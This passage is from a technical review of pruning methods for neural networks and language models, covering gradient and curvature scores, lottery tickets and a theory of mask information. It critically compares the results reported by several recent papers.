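Their scores based on Hutchinson's estimator matched or beat the early methods on several image classifiers. At sparsities of 90% and above, the curvature-only version beat magnitude pruning after training, which no early method had done in the experiments by Frankle and colleagues. The curvature-only version first needed a warm-up, which updates the averages stored in batch normalisation layers.

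The argument from movement is weaker than the accuracy results. A strongly curved direction usually combines many weights, but each score covers a single weight. Higher accuracy doesn't show that the score found the right weights, since better proportions of weights across layers would also raise accuracy. Gollini Navarrete and colleagues report that the warm-up reduces layer collapse, which suggests that better proportions explain the gain. Shuffling the masks of the best version would settle whether the choice of weights matters too.

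### Searching for the mask as a whole

Arora and Teuscher (2025), in *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, attribute the failures to a problem that more rounds and better curvature estimates only partly address. The scores ignore the interactions between weights. Their alternative optimises all the entries of the mask together:

1. Train the full network briefly, for 7.5 epochs in the case of ResNet-20, and freeze its weights.
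2. Give every weight the same probability of staying, equal to the fraction of weights to keep.
3. For each batch, draw a random mask from these probabilities. Its entries lie close to 0 or 1 but can take values in between, so gradients can pass through them.
4. Adjust the probabilities by gradient descent, so that the masked network's outputs move closer to those of the full network and the total number of weights stays near the target.
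5. After 160 epochs, keep the weights with the highest probabilities and finish training.

Because most weights are nearly switched off in every draw, a weight's probability reflects how useful it is in a sparse network, whereas SNIP measures the weight with all the others present.

The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 1.44% of the weights left. The unpruned network reaches 92.1%. The epoch counts include both the mask search and the final training.

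| Method | Accuracy | Epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery ticket rewinding | 80.90% | 3,058 |
| Concrete Ticket Search | 80.26% | 320 |
| Concrete Ticket Search, short version | 79.04% | 180 |
| SynFlow | 70.18% | 161 |
| SNIP | 67.73% | 160 |
| GraSP | 62.59% | 160 |

Lottery ticket rewinding takes so long because it removes only 20% of the remaining weights at a time. Getting down to 1.44% of the weights takes 19 rounds, and each round repeats nearly the whole training run. The search comes within 0.7 points of rewinding with about a tenth of the computation. Its short version takes only 20 more epochs than SNIP and scores 11 points higher.

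The comparison with SNIP isn't entirely fair, because SNIP scored an untrained network while the search started after 7.5 epochs, and SNIP improves when it is applied later. The shuffling test is better evidence that individual weights matter. Shuffling the searched masks lowered accuracy on both ResNet-20 and VGG-16, especially when few weights remained. The same was true of a version that searched on untrained weights, and re-initialising those weights also lowered accuracy. Which weights are kept can therefore matter even when pruning at initialisation. But the search takes 160 epochs and draws a great deal of information from the data, so this doesn't show that a score from one backward pass could find the same weights.

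Arora and Teuscher also tested whether SNIP and GraSP do what they were designed to do. They took SNIP's aim to be a small relative change in the loss and GraSP's to be a large gradient after pruning, and measured both on an untrained VGG-16. Masks from lottery ticket rewinding did better than SNIP and GraSP on these measures fairly consistently, especially at high sparsity, and plain magnitude pruning sometimes did too. The search, which optimised the measures directly, did far better than all these methods.

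What the result means for SNIP depends on how one interprets SNIP's goal. Lee and colleagues wanted to keep the connections that most influence the loss, in either direction, which isn't quite the same as keeping the loss constant. Before training, a mask could even keep the loss nearly constant by blocking the signal completely, because a ten-class network that gives every class the same probability has a loss of about 2.3, close to that of many untrained networks.

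The result for GraSP is more damaging. Arora and Teuscher's search produced masks with gradients orders of magnitude larger than GraSP's, yet the resulting networks were among the least accurate of those produced by the six objectives they tried. A large gradient is therefore a poor goal, and GraSP's Taylor estimate of it is also inaccurate.

The search's advantage is also limited to very sparse networks. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet at 90% sparsity, it reached 66.3% accuracy, compared with 71.3% for lottery ticket rewinding. Random pruning reached 64.6% in experiments by De Jorge and colleagues, but the training differed, so that comparison is rough. At 99% sparsity, the search did better than rewinding, with the correct class among its top three guesses for 65.4% of images, compared with 60.5% for rewinding. Arora and Teuscher acknowledge that their method can't match rewinding at sparsities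 where rewinding loses no accuracy.

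## Comparisons on pre-trained language models

Most of the networks in the earlier experiments were trained on the same dataset they were tested on. A pre-trained language model has learned from a huge body of general text before it is pruned, and fine-tuning it for a particular task then changes its weights very little. Sanh and colleagues plotted BERT's weights before fine-tuning against their values afterward, and the points lay close to the line that marks no change.

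*Frustratingly Easy Task-aware Pruning for Large Language Models* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a well-trained model sits near a minimum of its loss, where the average gradient is close to zero, and so drops the first-order term from the Taylor estimate. This leaves the Optimal Brain Damage score. Replacing each weight's curvature in that score with the average square of the weight's input gives Wanda, a popular pruning method that needs no gradients. The average squared input is the curvature of the squared error in the layer's own output, so it leaves out how strongly the final loss depends on that output.

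The case for dropping the gradient applies only to text like the model's training data, and only to the average over many examples. On a new task the average gradient is not zero, and gradients from single batches can stay large even at a minimum.

### Movement pruning on BERT

Sanh and colleagues pruned BERT while fine-tuning it on three tasks. In SQuAD, the model marks the part of a passage that answers a question. In MNLI, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, and in QQP, whether two questions have the same meaning. All methods had the same number of training updates, and the magnitude baseline used the same gradual increase in sparsity. The table gives accuracy for MNLI and QQP, and the F1 score for SQuAD, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well the marked words match the correct answer.

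| Task | Unpruned | Weights kept | Magnitude | Movement | Soft movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 88.1 | 10% | 78.5 | 81.7 | 81.5 |
| | | 3% | 54.5 | 76.3 | 79.9 |
| MNLI | 84.5 | 10% | 77.8 | 79.3 | 80.7 |
| | | 3% | 68.9 | 76.1 | 79.0 |
| QQP | 91.4 | 10% | 78.8 | 89.1 | 90.5 |
| | | 3% | 72.1 | 85.6 | 89.3 |

Movement pruning's lead over magnitude pruning owes little to how many weights it keeps in each layer. Sanh and colleagues tested both methods with one ranking for the whole model and with a separate ranking for each weight matrix, which removes the same share of every matrix. The two versions performed about equally well. The largest difference between them was 2.3 F1 points, for movement pruning on SQuAD with 3% of the weights kept, where its lead over magnitude pruning was 21.8 points. This is good evidence that movement scores are better at identifying which weights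 to keep within each matrix, which was not true of SNIP's scores on untrained image classifiers.

When more than 70% of the weights were kept, the order reversed, and magnitude pruning lost little or no accuracy while movement pruning quickly became less accurate. The theory of gradient flow suggests a reason. It predicts that movement pruning ranks a large weight that pre-training had already set correctly below a tiny weight that grew a little. Removing 30% of the weights by this ranking can remove large weights that the model still relies on, whereas magnitude pruning removes only small ones. When only 3% of the weights are kept, either method has to discard most of what BERT learned in pre-training, and keeping the weights that the new task enlarges probably helps.

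Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning Pre-trained Language Models Without Fine-Tuning*, found a lower crossing point. On MNLI and SQuAD, movement pruning did worse than magnitude pruning once more than 25% of the weights remained. Their method freezes all of BERT's weights and trains only the scores. A weight's score is then minus its value times the sum of its gradients, so it indicates which way the weight would move if it were trained.

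With 3% of the weights kept, the frozen model reached an F1 score of 81.4 on SQuAD and an accuracy of 80.9% on MNLI, averaged over five random seeds. Both scores were higher than those of soft movement pruning. With 80% kept, it reached 85.0% on MNLI, compared with 84.5% for ordinary fine-tuning of the full model. Jiang and colleagues took the movement pruning results from the earlier paper and used different training settings, so the choice of score may not account for all of the difference between the two pruning methods.

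Deleting a fifth of BERT's weights and leaving the other 80% unchanged prepared the model for the task about as well as fine-tuning did. The scores were therefore finding weights whose removal improves the model on that task, so pruning acted as a form of training. This affects what "important" means, because a deleted weight may have mattered a great deal to the original model.

The method also depends on a penalty that lowers the scores of the weights still in the network, so that the mask keeps changing after the sparsity reaches its target. Without the penalty, accuracy on MNLI at 3% fell from 80.6% to 69.2%, close to the 68.9% for magnitude pruning, and training on SQuAD did not converge at 10% or 3%. Ranking the weights across the whole model gave an F1 score of 79.3 on SQuAD at 3%, compared with 81.0 for ranking them separately within each matrix. The single ranking left too many weights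 in the large feed-forward matrices and too few in the attention heads.

### GradPruner and its missing control

Huang and colleagues tested GradPruner on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which have 32 layers each. They used eight datasets: two of medical questions, one of summaries of US bills, one of financial sentiment, and four of commonsense and science reasoning. The scores combine accuracy on the reasoning tasks with similarity to a reference answer on the other four. Removing 13 layers, or about 40% of the parameters, lowered Llama's average score by 0.2 points with full fine-tuning and 0.8 with LoRA. Mistral's fell by 1.1 and 1.0 points. The reported loss of 0.99% appears to be the average of these four drops as a percentage of the unpruned scores.

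Huang and colleagues report that removing about 30% of the layers (10 in Llama and 11 in Mistral) has almost no effect, and that removing one more causes a sharp decline. In their detailed results for Llama, the decline starts more gradually. The table gives the average score over the eight datasets, with and without merging some of the removed layers into the remaining ones.

| Layers removed | Full fine-tuning, no merging | Full fine-tuning, merging | LoRA, no merging | LoRA, merging |
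|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4 | – | 79.4 | – |
| 11 | 77.5 | 78.5 | 77.9 | 79.2 |
| 12 | 76.7 | 78.6 | 76.8 | 78.9 |
| 13 | 74.1 | 78.2 | 75.5 | 78.6 |

With full fine-tuning and no merging, removing 11 layers lowers performance by 0.9 points in total. Removing a twelfth layer lowers it by another 0.8 points and a thirteenth by another 2.6, so the steep drop starts about two layers later than Huang and colleagues suggest.

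At 13 layers, merging adds 4.1 points for Llama with full fine-tuning and 3.1 with LoRA, and about 3 for Mistral in both settings. This accounts for most of GradPruner's lead over other methods. Without merging, GradPruner scored 74.1 on Llama with full fine-tuning, above LLM-Pruner (73.4) and LaCo (73.6) but below SAT (75.0), which leaves out some neurons during training. GradPruner uses the gradient scores to choose which 20% of each merged layer's entries to use, but Huang and colleagues did not try merging a random 20%, so the gain could come from merging itself rather than from the scores.

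They also report no run that removes random layers or the layers with the smallest weights. This is the most serious gap in the evidence for the score. If a fine-tuned model can lose almost any 10 of its 32 layers, then finding 10 removable layers is little evidence that the score works. The comparison with a smaller model also limits the claim. Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned directly, scored 77.7, only 0.5 points below the pruned Llama, which still has 4.67 billion parameters.

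Their main argument for scoring early is that the 20 highest-scoring layers after 1% of the training steps were nearly the same as after full training. This shows only that the score is stable, since ranking layers by their position in the network would give perfect agreement.

A different experiment is more informative because it measures final accuracy. Huang and colleagues varied how much of training they used for scoring on HellaSwag, where the model picks the sensible ending for a short description. The pruned Llama reached 91.1%, 92.9%, 93.9% and 93.9% as the scoring phase grew, compared with 94.3% for the unpruned model. Only the score changed between these runs, so a poorly estimated score must have led to a worse choice of layers or merged entries. This is indirect evidence that the choice matters, by up to about 3 points. Huang and colleagues report scoring phases of 0.02%, 0.05%,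 0.08% and 1% of training. These labels are probably misprints, because HellaSwag has about 40,000 training examples and the two shortest phases would last less than one step.

GradPruner's lead also shrinks in easier settings and when the test data differ from the fine-tuning data. At 20% sparsity on HellaSwag, it scored 94.2% and SAT scored 94.0%. After fine-tuning on one set of medical questions and testing on another, GradPruner scored 71.7%, LaCo 71.1% and the unpruned model 73.5%.

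### Gradient norms for layers and attention heads

Removing layers without fine-tuning is a harder test. *GradMAP* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) computed the gradients of all the weights on each of 128 short Wikipedia passages, squared them, and added them up within each layer. It removed the lowest-scoring layer, scored the remaining layers again, and repeated. It used true squared gradients, unlike GradPruner's simulated ones, and did not change the remaining weights between rounds.

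Each method removed 25% of LLaMA-2-7B (eight layers for methods that remove whole layers), and the pruned models were tested on seven sets of commonsense and science questions. The unpruned model averaged 66.8%.

| Method | How it chooses | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GradMAP | Squared gradients, scored again after each removal | 56.1% |
| SLEB | Measures the effect of masking each layer in turn | 56.0% |
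| ShortGPT | Similarity of a layer's input and output | 54.2% |
| Subcloning | Size of a layer's output relative to its input | 53.9% |
| LLM-Pruner | Gradient-based removal of connected groups of weights | 52.9% |
| GradMAP, scored once | Squared gradients of the intact model | 50.1% |

The gradient score matched SLEB's direct measurements and took less than a sixth of the time. These figures exclude Liu and colleagues' second stage, which adjusts the remaining weights. Rescoring the layers after each removal was essential. When Liu and colleagues scored all the layers once and removed the eight lowest-scoring, the result was worse than with any other method they compared.

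Removing 13 layers from LLaMA-2-7B in this way lowered average accuracy by more than 20 points, to 46.3%, whereas GradPruner removed 13 layers from Llama 3.1 with a loss of 0.2 points. The models and tests differ, but the gap suggests that GradPruner's result depends heavily on fine-tuning and merging after the layers are removed.

Liu and colleagues support their score with an upper bound on the squared change in loss from removing a layer. The bound is the layer's score times a constant that depends on how much the layer adds to the signal and how its output responds to its weights. They conclude that ranking layers by score ranks them by worst-case change in loss, because only the score varies between layers. But the constant also varies between layers. A layer with a score of 1 and a constant of 10 has a bound of 10, while a layer with a score of 2 and a constant of 1 has a bound of 2.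 The bound would support the ranking only if the constants were nearly equal, and the paper does not show that they are.

The GradMAP comparisons do not include random layer removal. *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026) includes a random baseline for attention heads. It ranks heads by the size of their gradients and updates the ranking as it prunes. It beat random removal on the models tested, by a margin that grew with the number of heads removed, and stayed stable with more than 75% of the heads gone. Reversing the ranking gave much worse results. These controls show that gradient size carries some information about which heads matter, but not whether magnitude or another simple score would do as well.

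### PALS and the share that each layer loses

Gradient scores did far worse in *PALS* (Jamshidi and Shvets, 2026), which removed 50% of the individual weights in LLaMA-2-7B in one step, without retraining. It always used Wanda to choose the weights within each layer, so gradients could influence only how many weights each layer lost.

PALS gives every layer an importance score and standardises the scores, so that 1 means one standard deviation above the average. It then shifts each layer's sparsity from the target by 5 percentage points per standard deviation, up to a maximum of 5 points. With a target of 50%, every layer loses between 45% and 55% of its weights. The usual version scores a layer by the 99th percentile of its activations' absolute values. The table compares this version with other ways of setting each layer's sparsity, using perplexity (lower is better).

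| How the layer shares were set | Perplexity | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned model | 5.33 | – |
| Large activations | 10.96 | 9 |
| Same share for every layer | 12.92 | 8 |
| Random shares | 24.37 | 1 |
| Weight times gradient, absolute values summed over the layer | 38.61 | 1 |
| Size of the layer's gradient | 47.32 | 1 |

Jamshidi and Shvets suggest two reasons for the failure, both of which they call speculative. A layer may have small gradients because it has finished learning, so the score would prune it heavily even though the model needs it. Gradients also describe the effect of tiny changes to the weights, while pruning removes half of the weights at once. The first reason fits what happens under gradient flow, where a parameter's contribution to learning can differ from how much the loss rises when it is removed.

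The comparison is fair only if all the rows kept the same 5-point limit. Jamshidi and Shvets state that the random shares lay between 45% and 55%. For the gradient rows, they say they put gradient sizes into their own formula, which includes the limit, but they do not confirm the range. The results give reason to doubt that the gradient shares stayed within it. When they loosened the limit for the activation score, perplexity rose to 31.58 with a limit of 20 points and to 67.21 with no limit. The two gradient results fall between these values. It would be surprising if shifts of at most 5 points per layer raised perplexity as much as shifts of 20 points or more.

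Other details also reduce confidence in the numbers:

- The printed formula adds the importance score to the sparsity, so it would prune important layers more, while the text describes the opposite. If the gradient runs used the printed sign, they tested the reverse of the intended ranking.
- The paper says that removing the cap let the layers' sparsity range from 12% to 88%. Among 32 layers, no standardised score can exceed about 5.6, so at 5 points per standard deviation the sparsity can't move more than 28 points from 50%.
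- The gradient-size result is 47.32 in one comparison and 45.23 in another, for what seems to be the same experiment.
- The repeated runs differ only in how they break ties between equal scores. This should hardly affect the outcome, but the standard deviations are 0.40 and 0.59.

Even if it holds, the finding is narrow. The gradient and random results each come from a single run on one model from 2023. On the newer LLaMA-3-8B, shares based on activations lowered perplexity only from 10.48 to 10.45, and on Mistral-7B they made no difference. Jamshidi and Shvets report no gradient results for either model. The experiment also never used a gradient score to choose weights within a layer, so it doesn't test what SNIP and movement pruning do.

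It does agree with the GradMAP results that gradient sizes computed once on the intact model were a worse guide than simpler rules.

### Single weights and units in newer models

Gradient scores did better in work that lets the model adapt during pruning. Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely*, pruned LLaMA-2-7B in 32 stages. Between stages they trained a small subset of the remaining weights, about as many as the parameters in a rank-32 LoRA, and collected gradients from the same backward passes. Each weight's score is its current absolute value times its average absolute gradient since the last stage. The method ranks weights across the whole model and never restores a pruned weight.

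They replaced the score with each of two alternatives and left the rest of the procedure the same. One uses magnitude alone. The other averages the signed gradients before taking the absolute value. The table gives perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The unpruned model has a perplexity of 5.47.

| Score | 50% sparsity | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude times average absolute gradient | 6.66 | 10.99 | 20.98 |
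| Magnitude alone | 6.71 | 12.06 | 32.64 |
| Magnitude times absolute average gradient | 9.31 | 17.55 | 33.22 |

Using the gradient along with magnitude barely helps at 50% sparsity, but it lowers perplexity by about a third at 90%. The scores ranked in the same order on a second text dataset, though each result comes from a single run.

The bottom row shows that rankings get worse when gradients from different batches cancel, a problem Molchanov and colleagues avoided by discarding the sign before averaging. Multiplying by the signed average gave worse rankings than ignoring gradients altogether, while using the average of absolute values gave better ones. Tian and colleagues' reason for dropping the first-order term therefore applies to the signed average but not to the average of absolute values.

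The training between stages mattered far more than the score. When no weights could adapt, perplexity at 90% sparsity rose from 20.98 to 463. Magnitude pruning gave a perplexity of about 48,000 in one step without adaptation, and 32.64 with the gradual procedure. Randrianantenaina and colleagues did not test a random score, so it is unclear how much worse a random choice would do under the same procedure.

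These results seem to conflict with those of PALS, because ranking all weights together also decides how much each layer loses, and here a ranking that used gradients succeeded. Part of the explanation may be that a layer with a high total score can still have many expendable weights. Suppose layer A has 10 weights that score 10 each and 990 that score 0.001, while layer B has 1,000 weights that score 0.05 each. The totals are about 101 and 50, so a rule based on totals would prune B more, but a ranking of single weights would remove 990 weights from A before any from B. Language models can resemble layer A, since removing about 1,500 high-scoring weights was enough to break one with three billion. The repeated scoring and the training between stages could also explain the difference. No experiment separates these causes, and nobody has shuffled the final masks within layers to test whether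 the gradient helped by choosing weights or by setting the layer proportions.

Gradient scores also gain more over magnitude as sparsity rises when pruning removes whole units. *Resource-Efficient Pruning for Transformer via Low-Rank Importance Estimation* (2026) compares full-gradient scores, LoRA-gradient scores and weight magnitude on BERT, LLaMA-7B and Mistral-7B. All three did about equally well when little was removed. At 50% sparsity, the two gradient scores performed alike and magnitude trailed on every model. Mistral kept 89.7% of its original performance on untrained tasks with the LoRA score and 78.9% with magnitude. Magnitude did less badly on perplexity than on reasoning tasks, so comparing scores by perplexity alone can understate the benefit of a better one.

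The match between LoRA and full gradients shows that a score computed through LoRA can work. This makes GradPruner's shortcut more plausible but doesn't validate its particular formula.

Some newer methods combine gradients with other measures to limit the effect of gradient noise. *TriSP* (2026) scores each channel once by weight magnitude and once by average absolute gradient, scales both scores by the size of the incoming signal, and takes their geometric mean (the square root of their product). If noise makes a channel's gradient score 100 times too large, the combined score is only 10 times too large.

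## Over-parameterisation: how much can be removed whatever the score

In several of the language-model comparisons, the choice of score mattered little at low sparsity and a lot at high sparsity. Over-parameterisation can produce this pattern on its own. When a network has many spare parameters, almost any choice of which to remove leaves enough of them at low sparsity.

Suppose a network needs 100 signals, each supplied by ten interchangeable weights. Retraining can recover a signal as long as one of its ten weights survives. Pruning with a perfect score keeps one weight for every signal before it keeps any duplicates, while random pruning removes weights regardless of which signal they supply.

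| Sparsity | Weights left | Signals kept by a perfect score | Signals kept at random, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 100 | 99.9 |
| 80% | 200 | 100 | 89 |
| 90% | 100 | 100 | 65 |
| 95% | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| 99% | 10 | 10 | 9.6 |

At 50% sparsity, even a perfect score does almost no better than random removal, and at 99% the network fails whichever weights are kept. The score matters only between those extremes, starting at the sparsity where random removal starts to harm performance.

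Real models behave similarly. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) compares ways of removing layers from LLaMA-2-7B, which has 32. SLEB, which measures the effect of skipping each layer, and Shortened-LLaMA, which uses a Taylor estimate, gave similar perplexities after three removals (14.2 and 16.7) but very different ones after 12 (58.1 and 304.5). Jamshidi and Shvets saw the same trend when they varied the share of weights removed from each layer. Their method's advantage over removing equal shares grew as sparsity rose from 30% to 70%.

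Random removal can also do much worse than careful selection. Many recent language models are mixtures of experts, which split the feed-forward part of a layer into many small networks called experts and use a router to send each token to only a few of them. *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) removed experts from one of these models, GLM-4.5-Air, and tested it on programming problems. It compared random removal with REAP, a method that scores experts by their activations and the router's weights. With 32 experts left in each layer, random removal scored 0.5 and REAP scored 49.9. The scores were 3.5 and 59.3 with 48 experts left, and 22.4 and 64.2 with 64. REAP uses no gradients, so the result supports careful selection in general, not gradient scores.

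The point at which random removal starts to hurt also depends on how the network was trained. Pan, Aggarwal and Pixley (2026), in *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks*, switched off random units in small handwritten-digit classifiers, with a fresh random set on every pass. They varied the fraction separately for training and for testing. With 70% of the units off at test time, they found three regimes:

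- Networks trained with less than about 25% of their units off did worse at test time the more training data they had seen. Pan and colleagues call this phase "dementia".
- Networks trained with between about 25% and 70% off kept improving with more data ("eumentia").
- Networks trained with more than about 70% off did not learn, however much data they had ("amentia").

The boundaries looked sharp, and Pan and colleagues compare the one between eumentia and dementia to a known type of phase transition in physics. The evidence for that comparison is weak, because the training sets ranged only from 10,000 to 60,000 images. The networks had two to five hidden layers of 50 to 200 units, so we can't assume the thresholds hold for large models.

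### Removable weights, trainable subnetworks and the need for size

Over-parameterisation enters the pruning literature through three claims, which need different evidence.

The best-supported claim is that trained networks contain removable parameters. Magnitude pruning removed 93% of the weights from a trained VGG-16 without loss of accuracy, and even language models that break when they lose a few critical weights still work without many of the others. But these large networks had learned their tasks before they were pruned, so the results don't show whether a small network could have learned the same task by itself.

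Under the lottery ticket hypothesis, a large, randomly initialised network already contains a small subnetwork that trains just as well alone. *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) uses the wording of Frankle and Carbin's 2019 paper, which requires the subnetwork to match the full network's test accuracy in at most the same number of training steps. The usual way to find such a "winning ticket" is iterative magnitude pruning, which repeatedly trains the network, removes the smallest weights and resets the rest to their initial values. The ticket is the sparsest version that still matches the full network within a chosen margin. In deeper networks, the weights must instead be reset to their values from slightly later in training, so the evidence there concerns subnetworks of a briefly trained network.

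*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) concludes that lottery tickets are real and widespread, but that nobody has found a practical way to identify them in advance. It quotes Frankle himself as saying that people should no longer treat them as a research area.

In a stronger version of the hypothesis, the weights are not trained at all. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) describes a Wide ResNet-50 with random weights that contained a subnetwork as accurate on ImageNet as a trained ResNet-34. It also cites proofs that a sufficiently large random network contains subnetworks that approximate any given target network. These results show only that such subnetworks exist. An algorithm found the ImageNet subnetwork by learning from the data which weights to keep, instead of adjusting their values.

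In pre-trained language models, subsets of parameters suitable for training may be so common that no search is necessary. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning works when it updates only a random subset of the model's parameters, provided the subset is large enough. This is not pruning, because the other parameters stay in the model. But if a random subset is enough, success in training a subset chosen by a score is no evidence for the score.

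The third claim is that we need a large network to find a good small one. Arora and Teuscher partly weaken this claim by finding a small network without repeated full training. With 0.7% of ResNet-20's weights left, their mask search reached 74.0% accuracy in 7.9 minutes, while lottery ticket rewinding reached 68.3% in 95.2 minutes. However, every step of their search still computed with all the weights of the large network.

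Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, tested the claim on language models. They trained a model with the Llama-3.1-8B design on 200 billion tokens, removed about half of its parameters, and retrained the rest on another 50 billion. They compared the pruned model with models of the same reduced design that started from random weights and trained on either the last 50 billion tokens or all 250 billion. The table gives average accuracy on eight tests of commonsense, science and reasoning.

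| Pruning method | What it removes | From scratch, 50 billion tokens | Pruned and retrained | From scratch, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minitron-depth | Layers | 60.7% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| Minitron-width | Channels | 59.9% | 66.3% | 67.5% |
| FLAP | Channels | 57.7% | 66.5% | 65.1% |
| Sheared LLaMA | Layers, channels and heads | 58.4% | 65.9% | 65.3% |
| Wanda | Single weights | 61.6% | 68.1% | 67.2% |
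| SparseGPT | Single weights | 61.9% | 67.5% | 66.3% |

With the same 50 billion tokens, the pruned models scored 4 to 9 points higher than the models trained from scratch. When the models trained from scratch got all 250 billion tokens, the differences were at most 2 points in either direction. Xu and colleagues conclude that only removing single weights keeps an advantage in this second comparison, but FLAP and Sheared LLaMA, which remove larger pieces, also stayed ahead. A version of SparseGPT that keeps exactly two of every four weights fell slightly behind.

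The advantage of starting from the surviving weights rather than random ones also shrank as more parameters were removed, and it vanished at about 81%. These results suggest that a large parent model mainly saves training tokens, which is useful if the parent already exists. The total budget was small by current standards, though, since Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, 60 times as many.

### Counting the mask as parameters

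Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024), in *No Free Prune*, offer a theoretical reason why good tickets exist but are hard to find without training the large network. They argue that a mask chosen using the data is itself a set of learned parameters, so a network with few weights and a carefully learned mask may have more effective parameters than its weight count suggests.

They measure how much the mask has learned by its mutual information with the training data, the number of bits that knowing one reveals about the other. Suppose a pruning method produces one of four masks, each equally often across possible datasets. If the dataset fully determines the mask, the mutual information is 2 bits. If the dataset only narrows the choice to two equally likely masks, it is 1 bit. If the method doesn't use the data, it is zero.

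The theory extends the Law of Robustness, which Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved. The law concerns networks that fit noisy data too well, with a training error below the level that the noise in the labels should allow. Such a network has memorised some of the noise. The law sets a minimum on the network's Lipschitz constant, the steepest rate at which its output can change as the input changes. For n examples with d input values each, and a network with p parameters, the minimum grows in proportion to

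√(n × d ÷ p).

Memorising noise smoothly therefore takes about n × d parameters, far more than the n needed for memorisation alone. For 60,000 images of 784 pixels, n × d is 47 million. Kumar and colleagues prove a version for pruned networks that replaces p with an effective parameter count:

effective parameters = kept weights + mutual information between mask and data.

A mask chosen without using the data adds nothing to this count. If it removes 95% of the weights, the minimum steepness rises by a factor of √20, or about 4.5.

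A mask that depends on the data can add a lot. At 95% sparsity, 0.05p weights remain. The number of possible masks is the number of ways to choose 0.05p weights from p, and its logarithm in base 2 is the most information a mask can carry:

p × (0.05 × log₂ 20 + 0.95 × log₂ (1 ÷ 0.95)) ≈ 0.29p bits.

The printed formula omits a factor of p from the second term, which would lower the result to 0.22p. The next table repeats the calculation at other sparsities.

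| Sparsity | Weights kept | Most bits the mask can carry | Bits per kept weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50p | 1.00p | 2.0 |
| 90% | 0.10p | 0.47p | 4.7 |
| 95% | 0.05p | 0.29p | 5.7 |
| 99% | 0.01p | 0.08p | 8.1 |

The mask can account for a larger share of the count as the network gets sparser, which fits the finding that data-dependent masks help most at high sparsity.

The simple sum adds quantities in different units, because one weight can hold many bits. The formal theorem multiplies the number of kept weights by a logarithmic factor that depends on the range of the weights and how strongly they affect the output. If the factor is 1, the best possible mask at 95% sparsity raises the count from 0.05p to 0.34p, nearly sevenfold. If the factor is 10, the mask raises the count from 0.5p to 0.79p, an increase of less than 60%.

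The 0.29p figure is also an upper limit. A mask reaches it only if every possible mask is equally likely and the data determine which one appears. Kumar and colleagues assume, for illustration, that iterative magnitude pruning comes close to the limit, but they do not measure this in a realistic network.

The theorem also assumes that the labels contain noise, that the network fits this noise, and that the inputs come from a mixture of "truly high-dimensional" distributions, such as Gaussians, in which smooth functions stay close to their average. It gives a necessary but not sufficient condition for smoothness, so hiding a copy of the data in the mask would not by itself improve a network. The pruning experiments measure test accuracy, which is not the same as the smoothness of the fit.

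The constants in the theorem are also very loose. For the 60,000 images above, suppose the effective count is 100,000 and the squared error is 0.3 below the noise level. At 95% confidence, the theorem guarantees only that the Lipschitz constant is at least about 0.001, which any network that tells images apart easily exceeds. The theorem is therefore useful for showing how the minimum Lipschitz constant changes with size, but the value it gives is too low to be informative.

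### Experiments with stand-ins for information

Mutual information is too hard to compute for a realistic network, so Kumar and colleagues mostly measured two proxies.

One proxy is how much noise a pruned network can memorise. Kumar and colleagues trained small networks on 30 random points with random labels, on clothing images with added noise, and on noisy CIFAR-10 images. At equal sparsity, networks from iterative magnitude pruning memorised more than networks pruned before training. Kumar and colleagues attribute the gap to information in the mask. It could also come from keeping a better proportion of weights in each layer, and shuffling the mask within layers would have separated the two explanations.

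The other proxy is the correlation between the network's output and the noise in the labels. It rose during training and fell after each round of pruning, and adding enough noise to the gradients made it vanish. This correlation gives a lower bound on the information in the whole trained function, including its weights, but doesn't show how much of that information is in the mask.

Kumar and colleagues computed the mutual information of the mask itself only for networks with 21 parameters trained on six data points. Masks made after training carried more information than those from SNIP and GraSP, as the theory predicts. But at high sparsity every method removed all the parameters in some layers, and Kumar and colleagues do not consider the experiment representative.

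### What this implies for gradient scores

The theory predicts a problem for scores taken before training. SNIP computes its scores from one batch, which for handwritten digits is 100 labelled images. With ten classes, 100 labels contain at most 332 bits, while a mask for a network with 260,000 weights could hold up to about 74,000 bits at 95% sparsity. The images contain more bits than the labels, but a network needs information about the labels to memorise noise. SNIP's mask can hold very little of that information, however accurate its Taylor estimate is.

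The shuffling experiments are consistent with this. Shuffling a mask within layers preserves only the number of weights kept in each layer. SNIP's early masks lost no accuracy when shuffled, while masks made after enough training did. But a simpler explanation predicts the same result. Training makes some weights more useful than others, so a score can find differences that did not exist before training. The experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations.

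Scores that accumulate gradients have an advantage in this theory because they draw on many batches. Movement pruning updates its scores at every step of fine-tuning, so its mask could contain a lot of information about the task. The same is true of Arora and Teuscher's search, which runs for 160 epochs. Under its assumptions, the theory rules out finding a good mask without learning much from the data, but it doesn't rule out finding one with little computation.

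Removing whole layers limits this advantage. GradPruner removes 13 of 32 layers, which can be done in about 347 million ways, so its choice carries at most about 28 bits of information, however many gradients go into the score. If choosing layers well helps, it must be because some layers are already more useful than others, not because the mask stores information from the gradients.

Kumar and colleagues also warn that their theorem does not cover today's large language models, which see most of their training data only once and so do not fit the noise in it. They expect a similar result to hold for these models but have not proved one.

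### How much current language models can lose

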